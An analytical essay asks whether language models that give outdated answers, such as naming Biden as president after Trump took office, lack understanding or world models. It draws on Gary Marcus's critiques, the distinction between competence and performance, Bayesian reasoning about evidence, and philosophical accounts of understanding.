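# Whether failing to use known facts, such as who holds office, shows that a system lacks understanding

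## The question, and how a language model comes to name the wrong president

Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it, and they sometimes name a former office-holder as the current one. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president of the United States on 20 January 2025. Three days later, a reporter asked Meta AI, the chatbot of Facebook's parent company, to name the president. It answered "The current president of the United States is Joe Biden", then gave the date Trump was sworn in. According to Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion on name of US president* (2025), the company started an emergency procedure to fix the fault, and a spokesman said that all generative AI systems sometimes return outdated results.

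A stale answer is one that was once true but no longer is. Does giving a stale answer show that a system lacks understanding, or has no model of the world? Or can a system model part of the world well and still recall or update particular facts badly?

Much depends on where the wrong name comes from, and there are several places it can come from.

### From training text to a name

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. The aim is a plausible continuation. *Dissociating Language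 and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing in this objective refers to whether the continuation is true.

The finished model answers questions in the same way, one token after another. Given the words "The president of the United States is", it assigns probabilities to many possible names, and it gives an outdated answer when the old name gets a higher probability than the new one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, write this condition as P(old | q) > P(new | q), where q is the question. Both names can receive some probability because training text spans many years, and a model can learn both the earlier fact and the one that replaced it.

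A person can learn from a single sentence that the president has changed. Updating a language model's weights is harder, because they contain no single entry for "US president" that an engineer could overwrite. The engineer has to find and change whatever in the weights produces the old name. The change should also update some related facts (the previous president is now a former president) while leaving most others alone. Mahowald and colleagues call this a non-trivial task.

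Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. This date is not sharp. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists text up to August 2025, but the company's instructions to the same model give the end of May as its "reliable" cutoff. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Even the newest models are somewhat out of date. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in December of that year.

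### No clock, unless someone supplies one

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so its impression of the present comes from its training text and doesn't update as time passes. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured that impression in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave thirteen base models (models trained to predict text but not yet trained in conversation) sentence openings such as "In 1960 there", where the likely next word is "was", and recorded which verbs were probable. They moved the year forward until present and future verbs became more probable than past ones, and took that year as the model's implicit present. On average, it was 0.85 years from the training cutoff.

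They also put a date in the prompt and asked models directly what year it was. In a small model they had trained to expect a date line, the stated year matched the date for 94.6% of 351 target years. The implicit year, inferred from the model's verb tenses, matched for 1.7%. The best of the other models they tried reached 53.3%. Choosing a verb tense is very different from naming an officeholder, but the result suggests that supplying today's date may not update everything in a model that depends on it.

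A smaller test by the same researchers comes closer to the president question. They picked eighteen recurring events, among them the Summer Olympics and the inauguration of a US president, and asked for the most recent instance. Two small base models gave the answer that was right at the cutoff to only 4% of the prompts. They gave an earlier instance to 81%, and much less often a name that had never been right. After training in conversation, the same two models mostly declined to answer. The models have one billion and seven billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT.

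Developers of commercial chatbots can supply facts that a model's weights lack. One way is through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives as text before the conversation. Anthropic uses it to give Claude the current date. The February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, also states that Trump is the current president and took office on 20 January 2025. Anthropic included this line even though the inauguration fell four months before the earlier of the model's two cutoffs, so text about the new president was almost certainly in the training data. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows these prompts, attributes the line partly to where the cutoff fell. The line is absent from the prompt for the next version, Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

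Anthropic's later *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) replaces the particular fact with a general rule. When asked about "current officeholders," the model should give the latest information from before its cutoff, note that it may be out of date, and suggest web search. The current *System prompts* page explains that the published text is the version for some chats in which search is off. A model that follows the rule may still name the wrong person, but its answer will include that caveat.

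The other means is search. The chatbot's software queries the web and adds the pages it finds to the input from which the model predicts its answer. This costs money and takes time, so the software does not do it for every question. An automatic routing step estimates from the wording and context whether the question needs fresh information. In January 2026 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT a question about a news event that it had got badly wrong two days earlier, and this time it searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the decision to search had changed, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A chatbot with web access can therefore give a stale answer because the routing step wrongly decided against a search.

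### Why office-holders make a special test

The capital of France is the same in text from 1990 and text from 2025, but the holder of an office changes, usually on a date that anyone can look up. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats such a fact as a function of time. Each holder h has a start date and an end date, and the right answer at time t is the h for which start ≤ t < end. A fact has drifted, for a given model, if the right answer at the model's cutoff differs from the right answer now. Its dataset contains 1,342 such facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners, with tenures dated to the day.

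A researcher who has the whole succession written down can sort wrong answers into stale ones, which name an earlier holder of the post, and inventions, which name someone who never held it. Dates can also show whether the training cutoff explains a stale answer. Two of the paper's examples come from Llama 2, which had a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf. Wolf was governor at the cutoff and left office the following January, so the model gave the best answer its training text allowed. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel. The cutoff does not explain this error, because Tuchel had left the club in December 2020 and two other coaches had followed him before September 2022.

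A model may name the wrong president because the older fact appears more often in its training text. When the reporter put the question to Meta AI, there were 1,461 days of text from Biden's presidency and three from Trump's new term, although text from 2017 to 2021 also calls Trump president. Hossain and colleagues proposed this hypothesis, which is plausible but unproven. They tested it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and makers. A better test would examine one model at successive stages of training.

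The present tense in "Who is the president?" adds another difficulty, because the answer depends on when the question is asked. A 2022 newspaper that calls Biden the president is still a correct record of 2022, but its "is" refers to the day it was written. A language model is trained on millions of such sentences, which were true when written but name different presidents, often with no date nearby. A person reading an old newspaper can allow for its age by checking the date at the top of the page. Researchers give the model similar information by adding a date cue, words that specify the time in question, as in "As of 2024, who was the president?"

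### What it means to say that the fact was known

Critics usually complain that the chatbot failed to use something it knew. "Knew" can mean at least three things here, and an outdated answer shows something different in each case.

In the weakest sense, calling the newer fact "known" means that it was somewhere in the training text. A single mention among trillions of words may leave no usable trace in the weights, and outsiders cannot inspect the training text of most commercial models.

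A model can be said to know a fact if the fact is recoverable from its weights, meaning that some question brings it out without search and without the answer in the prompt. The facts a model can produce this way are its stored knowledge. If the newer fact is not stored, the stale answer results from a knowledge gap. If it is stored but the question does not bring it out, the stale answer results from a recall failure. The answer "Wolf" for Pennsylvania clearly results from a knowledge gap. The answer "Tuchel" could result from either, because Llama 2 may never have stored his successors, or may have stored them and still given his name the higher probability. The answer alone does not show which.

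Researchers distinguish a missing fact from one the model fails to recall by asking in more than one way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. A model may be able to complete a passage about Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they could not recall 25–33% of them, and reasoning recovered a good part of the loss. The study deliberately used facts that do not change, so no formerly correct answer competed with the current one, and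 its percentages do not carry over to presidents. But for presidents too, a wrong answer from a strong model is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

For office-holders, the corresponding check is to add a date to the question. Hossain and colleagues compare "Who is" with "As of" wording, and count a case as a conflict between stored facts only if the newer name comes out ahead with the dated wording but not with the plain one. The answer format can matter too. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when answering without the list.

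Finally, "known" can mean that the fact was in the model's input, either in the prompt or on a retrieved page, even if the weights don't contain it. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, includes a notice about events later than the model's training text and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". A stale answer here looks worse than a gap or a recall failure, since the model had been given the correction. The error is sometimes less serious than it looks, because a retrieved page can itself be out of date and lead the model to an old answer.

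Meta AI's reply probably belongs in this category. Meta cannot plausibly have retrained its model in the three days after the inauguration, which suggests that the sentence about Trump's oath drew on a search result or on the prompt. But the date of an inauguration is public long beforehand, so the model could also have produced it from text about the election. Meta's comment to Reuters does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, the answer included the new fact but still named the previous president.

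### World knowledge and situation tracking

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system uses to predict, infer or act. Authors differ on how stable and explicit the representation must be, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set a demanding standard. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish world knowledge from situation tracking, which is the most useful distinction for understanding stale answers. World knowledge includes general facts, such as who first walked on the moon, and common sense, such as the taste of a lemon. Situation tracking means following where people and things are, and what state they are in, as a story or conversation goes on. Their example of a failure to do this is "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." In 2024 they considered it an open question whether language models can track situations reliably, with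 some evidence that they can.

They place "Who is the current president of the US?" under world knowledge, as something easy to access but hard to keep up to date. That seems right for the question on its own. But suppose a user writes that the mayor resigned this morning, that her deputy has taken over, and that the town hall needs a letter signed by the mayor. To name the right person, the model has to follow the change within the conversation, which doesn't require updating its weights. The same model could get this right and then name the old mayor in a new conversation without that message. Its world model would be partial, accurate about the situation described in the conversation but out of date about the town.

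An outdated answer to a question asked without context is therefore mainly evidence about world knowledge. Meta AI's reply is also evidence about tracking, because the old name and the news that should have replaced it appeared in adjacent sentences. Whether success at either would amount to understanding is a separate question, and the meaning of that word is contested.

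## The argument from factual failure, and how much a wrong answer proves

Gary Marcus has argued since 2019 that language models never form proper world models, and he cites their factual mistakes as evidence. He made the case most fully in June 2025 in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, which defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of things in some slice of the world. By this definition an ant has a world model, because it tracks its own position as it wanders and can then head straight home. A database of people and their addresses also qualifies. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to where an address is stored and to the procedure that changes it. Marcus objects that nobody can do this for a language model.

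One of Marcus's main examples is Harry Shearer, an American actor who voices many of the characters in *The Simpsons*. Shearer comes from Los Angeles, a fact found on the first page of his Wikipedia entry, but according to Marcus, ChatGPT called him British. It had presumably been trained on thousands of articles about him. Marcus thinks it never combined them into a stable picture, so it may call him British one day and American the next, depending on small details of context.

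A month earlier, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), Marcus had explained how such an error could arise. He compares a model's output to a form with blanks, in which some person is a [nationality] [profession] known for something. Text about actors and comedians often contains the word "British", so a model is likely to put "British" before "actor", whoever the sentence is about. But that essay attributes the faulty biography to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above Google's search results, and not to ChatGPT. The discrepancy matters a little because AI Overviews draws on web pages, so the birthplace may have been in the model's input, whereas ChatGPT without search would have had only its stored knowledge.

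Shearer was never British, so this answer was not out of date. Marcus extended the diagnosis to outdated answers in January 2026, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, after ChatGPT and Perplexity gave answers denying that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He wrote that language models without outside tools are limited to the period of their training and "lack stable, revisable world models". In 2022, he had pointed to an example of a closely related fault, in which old data outweighs newer data in systems that take no account of time.

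The main statement of this argument is in *LLMs are not like you and me* (2025). Marcus asked GPT-5 for a list of Canadian prime ministers with photos and dates, and got a picture that showed Jean Chrétien twice and had William Lyon Mackenzie King dying before he was born. In another user's picture of US presidents, the dates implied that Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton were both in office for seven years. Marcus says that the data are easy to find, and that any system that could turn them into a proper world model could check its own work and "would not make this error".

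### The argument in premises

Marcus does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The correct fact was available to the system.
2. A system that understood the matter would use an available fact.
3. The system did not use it.
4. Therefore, the system does not understand the matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The argument's weak point is the word "available", which can mean two things. Shearer's birthplace was on Wikipedia, so anyone with a web browser could find it, and it was probably in the training text too. If that makes a fact available, the first premise is true of almost every well-known fact, but the second is false, because many people who understand what nationality is and could look up Shearer's don't know where he comes from. If "available" means that the fact was in the model's input when it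 answered, the second premise is much more plausible, but the first has to be checked case by case, and nobody has done that for most of the examples. Marcus remarks that a five-second Wikipedia search would have prevented the errors in GPT-5's list of prime ministers, which suggests that GPT-5 did not run one. The argument looks stronger than it is when the reader takes "available" to mean easy to look up in the first premise and present in the input in the second.

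Marcus could answer that a sensible system would have looked the fact up. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it applies less clearly to the language model, since in many chatbots a separate routing step decides whether to search.

The word "would" in the premise is also ambiguous. If it means "would always", a single failure proves the conclusion, but the premise is hard to believe because people who understand a subject still make slips about it. If it means "would usually", the premise is reasonable, but a failure is then evidence for the conclusion rather than proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a system that did understand would fail in the same way.

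Even a sound version of the argument supports only its stated conclusion, that the system does not understand the particular matter, such as Shearer's nationality or who is president now. The claim that the system has no world model is much larger, because it covers every domain. The claim that it understands nothing is larger still, because it also assumes that understanding requires a world model. Marcus moves between these claims quickly. In the June essay, he goes from errors in particular domains to the statement that language models never form proper models of anything. In the May essay, he concludes from the Shearer biography, among other things, that they do not know what a nationality is.

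Yet Marcus also grants that language models "have some kind of knowledge of the world", and in some ways far more of it than most people. He accepts that a world model can be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, so a mistake about one actor cannot rule out a world model, since an incomplete one would produce such mistakes. His definition requires a world model to be updatable, but only "ideally" up to date. A language model can therefore name the governor who held office at its training cutoff without violating the definition, though it probably does violate it if it still names him after the user has supplied the news.

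Marcus bases the larger conclusion on the range of the failures. Besides the biographies and lists, he cites illegal chess moves, invented book titles in a newspaper's summer reading list, a drawing of a puppy with five legs, and a shop that Anthropic let Claude run, in which the model announced that it would drop its discount codes and brought them back within days. He thinks the lack of a stable world model explains them all. I would call this a better argument than the numbered one if it didn't have two difficulties. Some of the failures have other explanations, and the failures have to be weighed against the successes.

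### Errors that later models correct

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested six prompts that had defeated the original version of OpenAI's GPT-3. A newer version got four of them clearly right. Alexander thought this fit a pattern in which Marcus shows that a model fails at a trivial task and says the task needs true intelligence, a bigger model then manages it, and the critics move on to a slightly harder task. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) similarly complains about people who deny that AI will do something and, once it has, say that nobody ever denied it.

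Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he cared about whether the general kind of failure persisted, and he saw no sign that the newer models had gained "cognitive models of the world". Developers might even have added the published examples to the training text. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new version had started to get wrong. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

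Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed, but he disputed what the failures would prove. He took Marcus to be arguing that a system that could model the world would never make ridiculous mistakes, so a single one shows that it lacks the ability. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model or not. The comparison illustrates his point, though it involved only one child. He thinks that world-modelling comes in degrees and that brains build it up from simpler pattern-matching. If so, a larger network might do the same. He put the odds of this near 50-50, and objected mainly to Marcus's confidence that the failures had already ruled it out.

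Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that ChatGPT has since drawn all five scenes in a bet he made with a commenter in 2022, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus listed new drawing failures he had found within minutes and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but stressed how much human guidance the proof had taken.

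Alexander and Marcus are partly arguing about different claims. Alexander is right that an earlier failure does not reveal a limit on all models of the same kind if a later one gets the question right. But the earlier model may still have lacked the ability, and the later model's success on a handful of prompts does not establish a general ability. As Marcus points out, many different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so "looking at a single output rarely tells you much". He suspected that the five prompts had entered the training data, and Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that the model also succeeds on new prompts of about the same difficulty. But Marcus's principle applies to failures too. A biography that calls Shearer British is also a single output, and several mechanisms could have produced it.

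Questions about office-holders are a poor way to settle this dispute. A model with a later training cutoff will name the 2025 president correctly because the name is in its training text, whether or not the model is any better at modelling the world. Its answer will be out of date once someone else takes office.

### What a system can do, and what it does when asked

Psychologists had to interpret failures long before chatbots existed, because they study infants and animals that cannot explain themselves. One of their main tools is the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. Firestone (2020) applies it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. Firestone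 gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim".

Infants can know that unsupported objects fall and still drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry. Dropping toys is a bad measure of this knowledge because babies have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tried a test that needs no hand control. They showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, and measured how long the infants looked at each. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

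Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. To remove that obstacle, researchers brought up a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

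Firestone finds a parallel in image-recognition networks. Researchers trained nine of them to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Blurry vision could not explain the failure. Neither could an awkward choice of answers, since people and networks alike had only "same" and "different" to choose from. Firestone concludes that these networks probably do lack the competence, but allows that a fairer test might one day show otherwise.

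He was writing about vision, but the reasoning carries over to language models, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply it to them in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine "knows" anything. Researchers routinely warn that a model can pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, for example by having memorised the answers. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers much less often consider that a model can have the ability and still fail. They call causes of failure outside the ability under test "auxiliary factors" and describe three kinds, each of which has a likely counterpart in stale answers.

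The most familiar kind is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The direct comparison often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar. "Who is the president?" makes an extra demand too, since the model has to work out the present date. Giving it the date removes that demand.

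A model can also fail because it has too little computation for the problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to fit glow sticks into mason jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few rounds the model preferred "jars", but after more rounds with the same weights it preferred "glow sticks". Something similar seems to have happened in the study by Calderon and colleagues, where models recovered facts through step-by-step reasoning.

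The third kind, called mechanistic interference, most resembles the case of a model naming the wrong president. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At one stage, a network had learned a correct general method but still did badly on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It improved later in training, as the memorised answers faded. A model that has stored both Biden and Trump as presidents, and gives the older name the higher probability, may be failing in a similar way.

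Whether that excuses the model depends on the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of that ability. If the ability is knowing the succession of presidents, competition between the names is independent of it, and a date cue may well reveal that the model knows the whole list. If the ability is keeping track of who is president *now*, then preferring the newer name is the ability itself, and failing to do so cannot be auxiliary. Marcus builds updating into his definition of a world model, so he will treat as central a failure that a defender treats as auxiliary.

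Critics also reply that a competence that never reliably shows itself explains nothing. Someone who claims to know the way to the station, but takes a wrong turn on every trip and gives a new excuse each time, does not know the way. If defenders of language models can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, no result could count against their view. Marcus accepts that world models leave things out, but he insists that what they do contain must be stable and trustworthy.

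This argument works against excuses that nobody can test, but not when a defender identifies the factor causing the failure and correctly predicts that removing it will make the failure go away. The glow-stick model passed such a test. Its competence explains why changing the number of rounds was enough to produce the right answer without retraining. If the failure persists despite every reasonable accommodation, as with Nim and the nine networks, the defender should give up the claim of competence. Users may reasonably side with the critics in either case, since a chatbot that names the right president only after careful prompting is unreliable, whatever competence it has.

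### How far one failure should move an opinion

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a failure proves. Take two rival hypotheses, that the system lacks the relevant understanding and that it has it. The odds on the first are its probability divided by the probability of the second, so even odds, or 1, mean 50% each. After a failure, the odds change by this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(failure | no understanding) / P(failure | understanding)

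The prior odds are the odds before the failure, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the failure is if the system lacks understanding than if it has it. If the ratio is 1, the failure is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind.

The numbers in the following examples are assumptions, chosen to show how the rule works. Both examples start at even odds, which is convenient and not unusual. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites a survey whose respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

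In the first example, a user asks who the president is, and a chatbot with no access to the date or to search gives an outdated answer. Suppose a system without understanding would do this with probability 0.6, because it tends to produce the most common name, which is sometimes the right one. A system with understanding would do it with probability 0.5, because of a knowledge gap or a recall failure. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If the probability that the system lacks understanding was 50% before the failure, the odds rise from 1 to 1.2, and the probability rises to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

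In the second example, the user supplies today's date and the fact that a new president has taken office, but the chatbot still names the old one. We again assume that a system without understanding would fail 60% of the time, but now assume that one with understanding would fail only 5% of the time, because neither the cutoff nor poor recall can explain the error. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, so the probability that the system lacks understanding rises to 12 / 13, or about 92%.

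People who start with other opinions end up elsewhere, although the same evidence moves their odds by the same factor:

| Probability of no understanding beforehand | After a plain stale answer (ratio 1.2) | After a failure with date and fact supplied (ratio 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% | 92% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

Marcus claims that a system with a proper world model "would not make this error", which in effect sets the bottom of the fraction, the probability that such a system makes the error, at or near zero. The ratio is then very large, and one failure is close to proof that a system lacks such a model. His critics think that a system with a proper world model could easily make the error, which puts the ratio near 1 and makes the failure weak evidence. The two sides can therefore agree on every example and still disagree about what it shows.

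The 0.6 in the second example may be too high, because a system with no understanding might still copy the new name from the prompt. If it usually did, its probability of failing would be lower. At 0.2, the ratio falls to 4 and the result to 80%. The possibility of copying also limits what a success would prove.

The result also depends on which conclusion is under test. The figure of 0.05 is for a system that understands how a change of office works and can apply it to the conversation. Suppose instead that the two hypotheses are that the system understands nothing and that it understands something. A system that understood only arithmetic, or only cooking, would understand something, but this wouldn't help it answer questions about presidents. If the average chance of failure among systems that understand something were 0.4, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the same failure would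 raise the probability that the system understands nothing from 50% to only 60%.

We can multiply the ratio again for each new report of the error only if the failures are independent, meaning that once we assume either hypothesis, one failure makes the next no more or less likely. Ten independent plain stale answers would give 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times, about 6.2, and a probability of 86%. But ten users who put the same question to the same chatbot get answers from the same weights, with the same training cutoff and the same tendency to give the old name. Once the first user has received a stale answer, the second will probably get one too, whether or not the model understands. If that probability is 0.9 on both hypotheses, the second answer has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and adds no evidence about understanding, though it helps show that the first was not an accident of random sampling.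 Stale answers from several companies' chatbots are better evidence, but still weaker than the same number of independent failures, since the companies train on much of the same web text.

The examples that reach the public are also a biased sample. Marcus writes that people never stop sending him examples of errors, but they have little reason to send him correct lists of prime ministers. As long as chatbots sometimes fail and many people use them, reported failures would accumulate whether or not chatbots understand what they say. Publishing every result avoids this bias. When Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in 2020, they published all of their roughly 150 trials, including the right answers.

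Failures provide more evidence when they have different causes. Asking who holds an office in a plain question, then with a date cue, and then with the new name supplied can separate knowledge gaps, recall failures and failures to use the prompt. These three tests on one office are more informative than a thousand screenshots of the same mistake. Repeating them with football coaches, company heads and changes invented for the test would show whether the fault is general, the question Marcus said in 2022 the argument was about.

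## What accounts of understanding and belief imply about a stale answer

Marcus's argument needs the premise that a system that understood a matter would use an available fact about it. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Two imaginary chatbots, both in use in March 2025, two months after Trump succeeded Biden, can help show where their views differ.

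The *corrected chatbot* names Biden when a user asks who the president is. The user then mentions that it is March 2025, without giving any name, and the chatbot changes its answer to Trump. The *inconsistent chatbot* names Trump in answer to the same question, but it says Biden will sign or veto a bill that Congress has just passed and names Kamala Harris as vice-president. The inconsistent chatbot would pass a test that asked only who the president is, and the corrected one would fail it.

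### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, someone can know that it is raining without knowing why, or what rain is. Understanding seems to need more structure. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a subject is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" about it. A child who has memorised the list of presidents knows dozens of facts but may understand nothing about the presidency.

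According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Kvanvig thinks that understanding a subject is compatible with false beliefs at its edges but not with false central ones. Whether "Biden is president" is central depends on the subject, and Kvanvig's own examples of things a person can understand include "the presidency, or the president, or politics". The holder's name is peripheral to the presidency, because the office has the same powers whoever holds it, but it is central to American politics in March 2025. So before it gets the date, the corrected chatbot could understand the presidency but not current politics. Kvanvig still needs to explain what makes a belief central. His view also has the awkward consequence that one false central belief removes all understanding of a large subject, however good the rest is.

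Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, thinks the connections are relations of dependence. Suppose a woman in a coffee shop nudges her table with her knee, and her cup spills. To understand why, an onlooker has to pick out the nudge as the cause, and not the music or the colour of the cup. Understanding a larger subject differs only in degree. Someone who understands the House of Representatives can represent what it takes for a bill to become law, who may speak and when, and how members choose their leaders. The person must be able to anticipate how a change in one part would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in the others, so accepting an accurate diagram on an expert's word is not enough.

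A system that understands the presidency in Grimm's sense can work out what else would change, and what wouldn't, if the president were replaced in different ways. When Trump replaced Biden by winning an election, the vice-president and the person who signs bills changed too, but the chief justice did not. If Biden had resigned in 2024, Harris would have become president and left the vice-presidency vacant. The inconsistent chatbot gets even the real case wrong, so it doesn't understand this part of the subject, although it answered the plain question correctly. The corrected chatbot has shown only that the name it gives can change, and Grimm would also want to know whether its other answers change with the name.

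Alison Hills reaches a similar verdict. She lists six abilities that a person needs to understand why something is so, including the ability to draw the conclusion from the reason for it and to do the same in a similar case. The inconsistent chatbot might well produce the sentence "Trump can veto the bill because he is president". On Hills's view that would not be enough, because people can accept someone else's explanation with only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion.

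Grimm allows that the standard for understanding may vary with the setting. He guesses that a person who accurately represents 40% of a structure might count as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam. If so, a chatbot that gives a stale answer could still count as understanding government when it helps a pupil with an essay on the separation of powers, but not when it briefs a lobbyist.

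Stale answers count against knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing a traffic light is red requires an ability to track it, so that one's opinion changes when the light does. A language model without the current date or a search tool fails this condition for the presidency even when it gives the right name, because it would give the same name if the president had left office yesterday. Most people would fail it too, but only until they saw the news. So a model can fail to know who is president while understanding the presidency fairly well.

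### One false fact or a broken connection

The two chatbots can be compared by how their other answers depend on whom they treat as president. Many answers should depend on this, including who signs bills and who is vice-president. A system has an isolated false fact if it treats the wrong person as president but its other answers would be correct if that person were president. It has a broken connection if its other answers do not change with whom it treats as president.

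Suppose a tester asks who is president, then asks nine questions whose answers depend on that. If the corrected chatbot's functions are sound, it gets all ten wrong without the date, because it names Biden as the signer of bills, Harris as vice-president and Jill Biden as first lady. These errors agree with one another, like those of a person who reasons correctly from an old newspaper. With the date, it gets all ten right. The inconsistent chatbot gets one right either way. A tester who counted errors on undated questions would rank the inconsistent chatbot higher, though it is the one that fails to connect who is president to the other nine answers.

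This agreement does not prove a sound connection. Text from Biden's term often mentions Biden and Harris together, so a model could have learned ten separate associations with those years and ten more with 2025. The date could then switch it from one set to the other without any answer depending on p. To rule this out, the tester can invent a change, tell the model that it happened this morning, and check which answers change and which stay the same. The spread of a changed fact to the answers that depend on it is called propagation, and researchers have measured it in models they edited or retrained.

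### Understanding that contains falsehoods

Catherine Elgin tolerates more error than Kvanvig. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin writes that to understand a topic is to reflectively endorse a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports non-trivial inference. The commitments need not all be true. Because science relies on idealisations that are strictly false, Elgin requires only "a sufficient but not slavish sensitivity to the facts" in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007).

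Two of her examples involve false beliefs that are central to their subjects. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle, but he understood the planets better than the astronomers before him.

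Elgin would not excuse every stale answer on these grounds. She accepts false models in science because they organise a mass of information and bring out patterns in it, and calling Biden the president in March 2025 doesn't make anything clearer. The corrected chatbot does have a different merit, since it responded to evidence as soon as the user supplied the date. The inconsistent chatbot does badly even by this lenient standard, because it fails to draw a very simple inference from its commitment to Trump as president. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) also discusses how far grasping a subject, on Elgin's view, takes a kind of know-how. The inconsistent chatbot lacks the know-how to use the name it correctly gives.

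Duncan Pritchard's reply to Elgin can also be applied to chatbots. He argues that a competent scientist who uses the ideal gas law knows it is an idealisation, so she has no false belief about gases. Similarly, a chatbot's answer of "Biden, according to my training text, which may be out of date" is true. Following Anthropic's instruction to add such a caveat would make Claude's answer meet a strict standard of truth, but the user still wouldn't know who the president is.

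The requirement to "reflectively endorse" one's commitments is harder to meet. It may exclude all language models, if they cannot examine and approve of their own commitments. But then a model would fail the test even if it named every office-holder correctly, so its stale answers would be irrelevant.

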